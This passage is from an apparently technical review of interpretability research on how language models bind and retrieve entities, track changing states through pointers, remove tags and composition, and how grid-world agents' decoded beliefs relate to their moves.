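| The fetched word | Last token | "tea", from the source story | After 56 |
| The pointer to "second drink" | Last token | "beer" | 34–52 |
| The addresses and payloads | The two drinks | "beer" | 33–38 |
| The original ordering IDs | Characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | "beer" | 20–34 |

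Patching the fetched word gave the predicted answer in all 80 pairs. The pointer result is the most informative because "beer" is not the right answer to either story. A patch that carried over the source's answer would have produced "tea", and a patch that had no effect would have left "coffee". The model behaved as though the patch had pointed it to the first drink and it had then read that drink from the base story. This happened consistently between layers 34 and 52.

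The last test worked only because Prakash and colleagues held the activations of the drinks fixed. When they let the model recompute them, the new ordering IDs reached both the address and the pointer. The two still matched, so the answer stayed "coffee". An edit that changes both sides of a match in the same way can therefore leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses the edited information.

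The opposite problem arose in stories that state whether one character can see the other. If Bob can observe Carla, he should know what is in her cup, and the answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a story in which the character could see into one in which the character could not:

- Patching the sentence about who can see whom worked between layers 10 and 23.
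- Patching the later tokens, in the question and answer, worked after layer 31.
- Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens together did.

Prakash and colleagues explain the gap with a third lookback. By layer 24, the model has made an address and a pointer from the sentence about visibility, and changing only one of them creates a mismatch. They suggest that this lookback fetches the ordering ID of the character being observed, but they could not confirm this because their stories had only two characters.

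Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. Prakash and colleagues also repeated some of the tests in Llama-3-70B with BigToM, a collection of more varied stories. The pointers and payloads appeared at similar layers, but the subspaces containing them were very different from those in the simple stories. A subspace found in one kind of story may therefore not work in another, even if the model looks up the answer in the same way.

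### Retrieval by position, by word and by direct pointer

The evidence for ordering IDs is strongest in texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that position alone could not explain the answers. They propose that models combine three ways of finding the right item, and they built pairs of texts in which each way leads to a different answer:

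| Place in the list | Base text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The correct answer is "tea" for the base text and "pie" for the source text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last token's activation from the source run into the base run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's output then depends on which signal it uses.

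| Way of finding the item | Signal in the source activation | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | "jam" |
| Lexical | The pair that contains "Ann" | "ale" |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | "pie" |

If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

A model that reads from left to right sometimes needs reflexive retrieval. Suppose the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" The activation at "Tim" cannot reflect the later word "tea", so a head cannot find "Tim" by matching on "tea". But the activation at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". When the question mentions "tea", the model can retrieve that pointer from the earlier "tea" and use it to fetch the name.

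Blocking attention between particular tokens supported this account. In questions where the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier mention and the token after that mention. In questions that favour lexical retrieval, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the word in the question to every listed item. The model can apparently produce the lexical signal from the word in the question alone.

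A simpler explanation for the answer "pie" after patching is that the source activation already contained the answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the base text. The model would still answer "cod" if the activation contained the answer itself, but not if it contained only a pointer, because the base text had no "cod" to point to. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched one layer later. The later result shows that the model was not just avoiding words absent from the text, so the earlier activation held a pointer.

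### Why position fails in the middle of a list

In lists of 20 items, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer when it selected an item near the beginning or end. When it selected an item in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the selected position, so the signal was still present but imprecise.

The activations suggest why. A linear probe could easily tell the first and last items apart by position, but the middle items overlapped, more so in longer lists. This fits the seven-box experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which equal steps along the ordering direction selected "map" twice and skipped "coat". It also explains why position seemed sufficient in earlier work, which used lists of two or three items, with little or no middle.

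Models rely more on the other signals where position is unreliable. Lexical retrieval was strongest when the answer was the last item in its group, and reflexive retrieval was strongest when the answer was first. For an answer in between, such as the genre in "John performed rock music on the piano", models used both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a causal model that gives each item in the list a score:

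`score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]`

Here *i* is an item's place in the list, and *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R* are the places selected by the positional, lexical and reflexive signals. *N* is a bell curve centred on *i_P*, so items near the selected position also get a higher score. Its width *σ* depends on *i_P*, so the curve can be wider when *i_P* is near the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the two places inside it are the same and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour a single item. The weights *w_lex* and *w_ref* can also vary with the place in the list.

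To fit the weights and the width, they ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R* in a list of 20, and averaged the language model's probabilities for each combination. They tested the causal model on combinations left out of the fitting. The table shows how similar its predictions were to these averages, where 1 means identical.

| Causal model | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
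|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, as one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The exact-position version, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as the prevailing view, did worse on average than giving every item the same probability. Much of its failure comes from treating position as exact, since replacing the single position with a bell curve closed more than half of the gap to the full model without any lexical or reflexive signal. Closing the rest of the gap requires the lexical and reflexive signals, and which one matters depends on where the answer is in its group.

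The paper's headline figure of 95% agreement comes from the average similarity of 0.95. This measures agreement with averaged probabilities, so it does not mean that the causal model correctly predicted 95% of individual answers. The figure is from only one language model, Gemma-2-2B, on one task about musicians, genres and instruments. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar trends in Qwen2.5-7B and on a task about sports.

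The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, with position dominating at the ends of the list and the other signals in the middle. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B were tested on all ten tasks, and the other seven models on two. The tasks were short templates, but varying the wording of each group made little difference.

Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups had a larger effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the lexical signal weakened as the text grew, while the model relied slightly more on position. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

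### When an edit to one route fails

Different ways of finding an item can back each other up, as can several copies of a state. For example, if researchers change the ordering ID of an item in the middle of a long list, the model may still find the item from the name in the question.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found such a backup when they traced how binding information reaches the last token. They asked the model which box held a certain item. When they blocked the last token's access to the item's name in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Blocking access to only the token after the name lowered accuracy by one percentage point, but blocking access to both lowered it to 8%. The token after the name held a copy of some of the information, which mattered mainly when the name was unavailable.

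*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a similar result in a model that takes images as well as text. The model had to read a letter from one panel of an image, which it normally did using 32 attention heads. When these heads could not read from the image, the model still gave the same answer 88.2% of the time. A search through all 1,152 heads for replacements found no small set that explained this. Blocking the best candidates as well only lowered the rate to 82.1–86.2%. The paper concludes that the 32 heads are sufficient but not necessary.

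Researchers can reduce this problem by changing several routes together. In the list experiments, conflicting signals showed which route the model followed, but made each signal look weaker than it would be with support from another. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal select the same item as the lexical or reflexive signal, Gemma-2-2B consistently answered with that item.

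## What drives the answer after an entity changes state

In most of the lookup experiments, objects stay where the text first puts them. When objects move, a model could get the right answer in two ways. It could keep a running state of the boxes' contents, update it after each operation, and read the answer from it when the question comes. Or it could gather the relevant parts of the text only after the question names a box.

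*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why it is hard for a transformer to keep a running state. An update combines the previous state with the latest operation. If the previous state first becomes available at layer 10, the updated state can't be available before layer 11. Each update therefore pushes the state deeper, until the model runs out of layers. The model can avoid this problem by gathering the relevant operations at the end, if it can process them in parallel.

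### Looking for a running state

Tang and colleagues used the boxes task to look for a running state in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They reworded the texts so that every object comes before its box, as in "the watch is in Box 1".

One probe per object, trained on the activation at the final "the", predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, or that it was in none. In CodeLlama, these probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for the queried box's contents came close to 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other probes easily detected whether the text had mentioned an object. The activation therefore seems to carry the mentioned objects and the contents of the queried box, but little information about where other objects are. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

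Once the question names one box, the model doesn't need the contents of the others to answer it, so the final token may be the wrong place to look for them. Tang and colleagues also probed the box's label in each operation, where the model has just processed the change. In CodeLlama, these probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. At the final "the", the figures were 63% and 57%. A box's contents are thus much easier to decode after the question names it, although the probes still make many mistakes.

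Liu found a similar result with bAbI stories, where a small nonlinear probe trained on single activations from the ends of sentences located people correctly only 50.9% of the time. A model could still keep a running state by spreading it across many tokens or storing it in a form that the probes can't read, but these results give no evidence that one activation holds an up-to-date record of the whole situation.

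Tang and colleagues found that the box's earlier contents and its final contents were most readable in about the same layers, with lower accuracy for the earlier contents. If the model applied the operations one at a time after reading the question, in successive layers at the last token, the earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers. The authors would expect the result they found if the model combined the operations in parallel, because successive states share most of their objects and a probe for one state can partly succeed by reading another.

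### How models add and remove objects

CodeLlama handles "Put the watch into Box 1" much like a statement that the watch is in Box 1. Path patching experiments showed the same four groups of attention heads for objects added later as for those in the opening description. The heads that act at the last token overlapped considerably between the two cases, but those that act at the boxes' labels were mostly different. Even so, the subspace that carries a described object's list position worked about equally well for an added object.

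Removal is different because the model has to leave out an object it has read about. Tang and colleagues compared the model's logits with and without a sentence that removes one object. The sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's logit least. When the object was removed from a box other than the queried one, its logit also fell relative to those of the remaining objects, but by less. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested showed the same pattern.

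The researchers suspected that the model marks a removed object with a signal, which they call a remove tag, and that this signal later suppresses the object in the answer. To find it, they trained a probe for each combination of object and box to classify the object as absent from the box, present in it or removed from it. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2". Across all operations, they were more accurate at the box number than at the object name.

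Much of that advantage comes from moves. In "Move the jar in Box 2 to Box 1", the jar leaves Box 2 and enters Box 1, but the model processes "jar" before it reaches either box number. When Tang and colleagues left out moves, the probes at the object were almost perfect and those at the box became much less accurate.

To see which signal the model uses, they erased the probe's directions one layer at a time on 100 texts that the model had answered correctly. They counted an edit as successful if the model then named the removed object and still named the others in the box. Erasing the tag at the object's token succeeded in early layers, but erasing it at the box's token never made the model name the removed object. In CodeLlama, erasing the tag at the box's token across many layers also failed, as did pushing the activation towards "present". Llama-3.1-70B showed the same difference between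 the two tokens.

When the operation was "put", erasing the "present" signal at the box's label made the model omit the new object while keeping the old ones. The failure at the label is therefore unlikely to mean that such edits never work there. Instead, the removal signal at that token seems to be decodable but unused.

This suggests that the model removes an object from every box. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the activation at "jar" can't depend on the "2" that comes after it. If only the tag at "jar" affects the answer, the model will tend to leave out the jar whichever box the question is about. This isn't certain, because at "jar" the model could use information from earlier in the text about where the jar was first put. But accuracy on the original task couldn't reveal the problem, because each object there is in only one box, so removing it from every box always gives the right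 answer.

### The failures that the tag predicts

Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which removing an object everywhere gives the wrong answer. These shortened examples all end with a question about Box 2, which should contain the watch:

- **Wrong box:** The watch is in Box 2. Remove the watch from Box 1.
- **Duplicate:** The watch is in Box 1. The jar and the watch are in Box 2. Remove the watch from Box 1.
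- **Reintroduced:** The watch is in Box 1. Remove the watch from Box 1. Put the watch into Box 2.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer fixed this error.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: omitted (%) | Repaired (%) | Llama-3.1-70B: omitted (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| Duplicate | 56 | 73 | 27 | 74 |
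| Reintroduced | 62 | 24 | 1 | 50 |

The duplicates are the clearest test, because the instruction is possible to follow and refers to only one of the two objects. Both models often removed the other object too, and erasing the tag fixed about three quarters of these failures. The instruction with the wrong box is harder to interpret, because a reader might reasonably assume that the writer wanted the watch gone and mixed up the boxes.

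When an object is removed and then put back, the model also has to track that "put" came after "remove". Tang and colleagues think this is why erasing the tag repaired few of CodeLlama's failures. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on these texts, so its repair rate is based on only a handful of failures. Its success shows that a removal tag doesn't always override a later operation.

These models often failed the task itself. On texts with one removal, CodeLlama got the first word right 84% of the time but the whole answer right only 32% of the time. Tang and colleagues mostly analysed texts on which the first word was right. After one change to the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B got 91% of whole answers right when the prompt included two solved examples, but only 29% in the plain format they used for most experiments.

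The results may also apply only to this kind of text. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that tracking objects through numbered boxes is a more procedural task than following a story, and that this may explain why earlier work found entity tracking only in larger models. But their evidence comes from models' answers, so it doesn't show whether models use a removal tag in stories.

### Models that combine state changes

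Models can learn to combine state changes across layers. Li, Guo and Andreas showed this with permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after every rearrangement in a sequence of 100, and found evidence of two algorithms.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements. For four rearrangements *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, it can work out the joint effect of *a* and *b* and that of *c* and *d* at the same time, and then combine the two. This gives the same result as applying the four in turn. In an idealised version, the activation for rearrangement *t* after layer *l* is

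`h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1)`

where the dot means "followed by". The number of rearrangements covered doubles with each layer, from two to four to eight. Seven layers are enough for 100, so the model avoids using a new layer for every update. Along the way, an activation represents what a stretch of rearrangements does, and only becomes the full state once the stretch reaches back to the start.

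In the parity-associative algorithm, the model first computes the parity of the whole sequence of rearrangements. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether this takes an even or odd number of swaps. The parity of the sequence depends only on how many odd rearrangements it contains, not on their order, so the model can compute it early. With three objects, the parity rules out three of the six possible orders. The model then narrows down the rest by combining rearrangements as in the associative algorithm.

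Li, Guo and Andreas used probes and prefix patching to tell the algorithms apart. In prefix patching, they restored the original activations from the first token up to a later one, and varied where the restored span ended. The original and changed inputs could lead to final orders with the same parity or opposite parities.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the order | Accuracy grows roughly exponentially with depth | The same |
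| Probe for parity | Parity becomes readable only in the last layer, or never | Parity is readable from early layers |
| Patching, same parity | The stretch to restore grows exponentially with depth | The same |
| Patching, opposite parity | The stretch to restore grows exponentially with depth | After the early layers, full recovery requires restoring the whole sequence |

The last row differs because the last token already holds the parity of the changed input, so restoring earlier tokens can't correct it. In some intermediate layers, patching recovered part of the right answer but left the parity wrong.

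Li, Guo and Andreas stress that a model could match these patterns without following either algorithm exactly. About half of the GPT-2 models matched each algorithm, and sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which one a model matched. Models that matched the associative algorithm generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

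Tang and colleagues suggest that their models didn't combine state changes because the texts make it unnecessary. The objects appear in the text, and each operation includes the name of the object it affects, so a model can find and copy the right objects without working out each intermediate state. In the permutation task, by contrast, an operation specifies only how to rearrange positions.

Oh and Demberg's swap task can test part of this explanation. In one text, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the next sentence swaps the items of Box S and Box R without naming any objects. If naming objects in operations is what discourages updating, models should be more likely to update the boxes in this task.

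Oh and Demberg found little sign that language models use the entity states that can be decoded from them. They tested Gemma2-9B on text in which a swap puts a sock in a new box. They changed one part of the text at a time and patched activations to trace how that information reached the answer. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the last token, without passing through the label of its new box. Information about the boxes took effect from the swap sentence onwards.

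They also compared patching at the full stop after the swap with patching at the colon where the answer begins. At the full stop, the patch mainly affected the answer about one box. At the colon, it had a stronger effect whichever of the three boxes the question was about. But the colon comes after the question, and the model could have stored an updated state across several earlier tokens, so the direct route from the word "sock" is better evidence that the model leaves the original pairs as they are.

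Oh and Demberg call the mechanism retrieval-conditioned rebinding. After the swap, the model still stores Box R with the rabbit as the first pair and Box S with the sock as the second. When asked about Box R, it uses the swap to change the tag it looks up from "first" to "second", then retrieves the sock.

To test this, they edited the queries and keys of the heads that select where to read. They estimated how these vectors differ between pairs by averaging over texts with different words. Either shifting the query from "first" to "second" or exchanging the tags in the two pairs' keys should make the heads read from the second pair. Together, the two edits should cancel out.

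The table shows the change in the log ratio of attention to the other pair over attention to the original pair. A positive number means attention shifted towards the other pair.

| Model | Query | Keys | Both | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

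Gemma2-9B behaved as predicted, and its answers mostly shifted with its attention. Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern, but so weakly that the evidence for the Gemma family comes mainly from one model. In the Llama models, only shifting the keys had a clear effect, and shifting the query as well did not cancel it. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models carry the binding information mainly in their keys. Another possibility is that averaging missed the right direction for Llama's queries, since the method assumes that tags correspond to fixed directions.

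Shifting attention didn't always change the answer. In Gemma2-9B, changing the keys at the boxes' labels alone shifted attention by 1.92 but changed the difference between the two answers' logits by only 0.04. Changing the keys at the objects alone changed that difference by 4.35. The contrast was similar in Llama3.1-8B.

The swap results count against the idea that models assemble the answer at the end only when operations name the objects. They don't rule out the other half of the explanation, because the model can still copy the words "rabbit" and "sock" from the text. The task also needs only one change of tag. Oh and Demberg got similar results with five boxes and an irrelevant second swap, but a long chain of swaps affecting the same box would be closer to the permutation task.

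The difference may also come from training. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) points out that Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to output every intermediate state. This directly rewards a model for computing the states. The models in the box experiments had learned from general text and had to answer only one question at the end.

The operations also differ in how much they depend on each other. The last operation that names the watch is usually enough to locate it, but the effect of a rearrangement on an object depends on where earlier operations put it. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related contrast in models' written reasoning about entities on a line. The models tried to collect all the updates for one entity and solve them together, out of sequence. This works when entities move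 by fixed distances, which add up in any order, but not when they swap places. Models that struggled followed the fixed moves more coherently than the swaps.

Training a model on permutations with only the final order as its target would help to separate these explanations. If the model still combined rearrangements across layers, the reward for intermediate states could not be the main reason. Training a model to report the contents of all the boxes after every operation would test the same explanation by adding that reward to the box task.

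### Old values that compete with the current one

If a model selects information when it answers, it can give a wrong answer even though the latest state is available. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with conversations in which a user's preferences change several times. In one example, the user's preferred learning style changes from visual to reading, a later message mentions the earlier choice, and Qwen2.5-7B still answers "visual".

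When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, a probe at the answer position still assigned the current value average probabilities of 84.8% and 82.2%, respectively. With shuffled labels, probes assigned it 3.2% to 6.4%. The models therefore still encoded the current value, though this doesn't show that they used it.

To find where the selection went wrong, Guo and colleagues paired 120 simpler texts that Qwen got wrong with versions it got right. The successful versions had the same values in the same places, but assigned the earlier values to other variables so that they no longer competed. Replacing Qwen's activations in late layers with those from the successful versions recovered most of the difference between the two answers' scores, while replacing them in early and middle layers recovered almost none. Replacing only the keys of the old values recovered 49.2% of the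 difference, but replacing the key of the current value made the error worse.

A correct update does not guarantee a correct answer if the model still has to choose between the old and new values later. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the key at the latest update with one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question.

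Much stronger models also fail when the history is long. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18, though the length limit cut off nine of Opus 4.8's other replies. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the current state, so they had trouble working out the state from its history. The experiments on activations don't show whether these models fail for the same reason as Qwen and Pythia.

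### Why encoders can revise an early mention

In BART and T5, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) decoded a beaker's final state from the activations at the words that describe its initial contents, and swapping those activations changed the next instruction. Those activations can reflect later events because the encoders in BART and T5 attend to later words. In a decoder-only model such as CodeLlama or Llama, the activations at those words can't reflect anything that happens later, so the 2021 results need not conflict with the findings above.

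The encoders in BART and T5 attend in both directions, so a later instruction can affect the vectors at a beaker's description. A decoder-only model has to represent the change in the beaker's state at a later token and combine it with the original description to produce the answer.

The TextWorld probes fit this account. For T5, they recovered every fact about the current state in 51.5% of cases from the first mention of each entity and in 58.6% from the last. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start would have been correct in 9.7% of cases. Even the earliest mentions therefore seem to carry information from later in the text, although the probes may also have learned what TextWorld rooms are usually like.

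The tasks also favor different strategies. In Alchemy, the models had to produce a possible next instruction, which could involve any of the seven beakers, so every beaker's state mattered. In the boxes task, the question is about one box, so a model can ignore the others.

The encoder results also do not show that BART and T5 apply the instructions one at a time. The vectors for a beaker could combine all the instructions about that beaker in parallel, much as the last token does in a decoder-only model. The encoder would then also assemble the state from the whole text, but it would store the result at the beaker's first description rather than assembling it when a question is asked.

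## From represented state to chosen action in games

When a model completes "Box 1 contains the", the right answer is part of Box 1's state. An agent in a game has to combine the state with a goal to choose an action. If a door is locked, the best move may be to unlock it, look for the key or ignore the door, depending on where the key is and what the agent is trying to reach. The Othello and chess edits don't test this step, because whether a move is legal doesn't depend on the player's goal.

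The agent's goal also affects what a state edit can show. Changing a door's represented state from locked to open should change the next move if the agent needs to go through that door. If the agent needs to go the other way, the best move is the same whether the door is locked or open, so even a perfect edit would have no visible effect.

Many agents also reason in writing before they act. Once an agent has written that a door is locked, its next move can depend on that sentence instead of on the activations at the original description. Dai and Fan ran into this problem when they transplanted a state into Gemma and the model recomputed the original locations from the text.

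### How much of the state an agent needs

An agent can often choose well without keeping track of everything. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) tests which parts of a state a model keeps while it plans. The model reads a description of containers, the objects in them and a target arrangement. It then has to list the steps that reach the target, which can be moving between containers, picking objects up or putting them down.

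The study used state abstraction from reinforcement learning, which treats two states as the same if the difference between them doesn't matter for some purpose. Suppose the agent is at Box 2, which holds a watch that belongs in Box 1, and everything else is in place. The table shows three levels of abstraction, from the most detailed to the coarsest.

| What the abstraction preserves | Two states count as the same if | What the model has to keep in the example |
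|---|---|---|
| How the world changes | Every action has the same reward and the same consequences | Where the agent and all objects are, and where the objects belong |
| The value of each action | Every action leads to the same total future reward | What the agent holds and has nearby, which boxes it still has to visit, and which object comes next |
| The best action | The same action is best | The watch comes next, and it is within reach |

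With only examples in the prompt, Llama2-13B reached the target 3% of the time. After fine-tuning on the task, it succeeded 88% of the time. Li, Cao and Cheung then trained probes on the activations from which the models predict the next step. Models that did the task reasonably well tended to keep the goal-relevant abstractions rather than the full state, while models that performed close to chance kept none of these well.

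These experiments involve only probes, so they don't show that the models used the goal-relevant information. But they fit the contrast between Othello, where the task requires the whole board, and the boxes task, where a model can ignore the boxes it isn't asked about.

### Decoding the map an agent acts on

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared an agent's moves with the map they could decode from its activations. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. At each step it received a whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and moved up, down, left or right. A small grid looks like this, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls:

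```
# # # # #
# _ _ G #
# _ # # #
# A _ _ #
# # # # #
```

The best first move here is up. If the agent's representation put the goal in the bottom right corner, two cells below its real position, the best first move on the represented map would be right, even though moving right leads to a dead end on the real map.

Arghal and colleagues decoded such a map by training a probe with one hidden layer on activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. For each cell, the probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 × 11 grids, it was right for 75.7% of cells, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry because the probe usually marked several cells around the true position of the agent or the goal, but its single best guess was on average less than two steps away. It identified walls less reliably, which fits the idea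 that the activations hold mainly what the agent needs for its goal.

They then computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the agent did:

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real map (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Real errors that were optimal on the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
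| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Average | 86.9 | 82.5 | 57.9 |

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the agent's errors may come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

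However, the real map explains the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded one. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real map, depending on the grid size. The agent therefore seems to have information about the grid that the decoded map lacks.

Some of the 57.9% agreement may also be accidental. In open space, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a map with the goal in the wrong place will make some errors look right by chance. Agreement was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes, where only one route leads to the goal. Comparing the agent's errors with maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the agreement is accidental.

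After the agent had reasoned in writing, the probe's accuracy across grid cells fell from about 75% to 60%, while another decoder, which predicted the agent's next move, improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. By the time the agent acts, its activations hold less decodable information about the grid and more about the move.

### Moving the agent or the goal

Arghal and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the represented positions affect the agent's move. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. The two grids in a pair had no best move in common, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the agent chose a best move in both grids.

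The researchers replaced activations at four places: all the grid's tokens, only the changed cells, the end of the prompt, and the end of the reasoning. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. The move changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the grid's tokens or at the token immediately before the action. As a control, they patched between grids that call for the same move, and the move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

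The successful patches confirm that the move depends on the grid, but they don't identify an internal map that the model uses to choose the move. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is much like editing the prompt. Patching every layer at the token before the action includes the last layer, which determines the next word.

The single-layer failures don't rule out such a map either. As in Othello-GPT, the model may recover the original state from activations that the patch didn't change. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is distributed across layers. Their patches replaced whole activations and did not edit the decoded map, so the match between the agent's moves and that map remains a correlation.

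### The belief-action gap

An agent with a correct map can still move badly because something other than the goal attracts it. In one of the grids that Arghal and colleagues tested, the key was useless because there was no door. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. To explain a bad move, researchers therefore need to separate the state the agent represents from the outcomes it tends to favour.

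In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b on a 9 × 9 grid where the agent has to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. They used probes to estimate where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes assign a probability to every possible state, and the paper treats this distribution as the agent's belief.

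They estimated what the agent favours from its choices. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for values that would explain the observed moves, so that states the agent tends to move into get higher values. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent loses by its move, given its decoded belief:

`R = max_b E[g(T(s, b))] − E[g(T(s, a))]`

Here *a* is the move the agent made, and *b* stands for each of the four moves it could have made. *T(s, a)* is the state that results from move *a* in state *s*, and *g* is the estimated value of that state. *E* averages over the possible current states, weighted by the probes' probabilities.

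For example, suppose the probes give a 75% chance that the agent is in cell X and a 25% chance that it is in cell Y. The other two moves are worse than these:

| Move | Value if in X | Value if in Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 2 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 |
| Right | 1 | 6 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.25 |

If the agent moves right, its belief-action gap is 3.5 − 2.25 = 1.25. If it moves up, the gap is 0, even if it is in Y and should have moved right. That error would come from uncertainty about the state. An agent that knew its location could expect 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5 points, so knowing the location would be worth 1 more point.

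A gap of 0 also doesn't mean that the move helps the agent reach the goal. The values come from the agent's own choices, so an agent that consistently walked towards a useless key could have a small gap.

Okcu and colleagues measured the gap twice in each of 3,194 decisions, once for the move the agent made when forced to answer immediately and once for its move after reasoning. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The state also became harder to decode. On states left out of the probes' training, the probes' accuracy at decoding whether the agent had the key fell from 100% to 89.5%, and the share of location guesses within one step of the truth fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. The agent's moves became more consistent with its decoded belief even though that belief became less precise. In the decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning, the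 gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288.

This comparison depends on how well the estimated values describe the agent. In new states, they predicted only 29.2% of its immediate moves and 45.2% of its moves after reasoning, when guessing would give 25%. Values that predict the moves better tend to narrow the gap, so some of the decrease may come from the better fit.

The agent's answers about its surroundings offer more direct evidence. In three cases, it moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues caution that asking may bring out information that the model did not use when it chose the move.

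They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked the agent which move it preferred and what it believed the current state was. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers about neighbouring walls, the key and the door changed in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all the answers stayed correct. Errors about the agent's immediate surroundings therefore explain few of the changes in its preferred move. However, the questions did not cover the whole route to the goal, so the agent's belief about a wall further away could have changed.

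### Changing the reasoning or the activations

At different points in the agent's written reasoning, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was the correct move. This usually made the agent switch, though less often when it already strongly favoured another move. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

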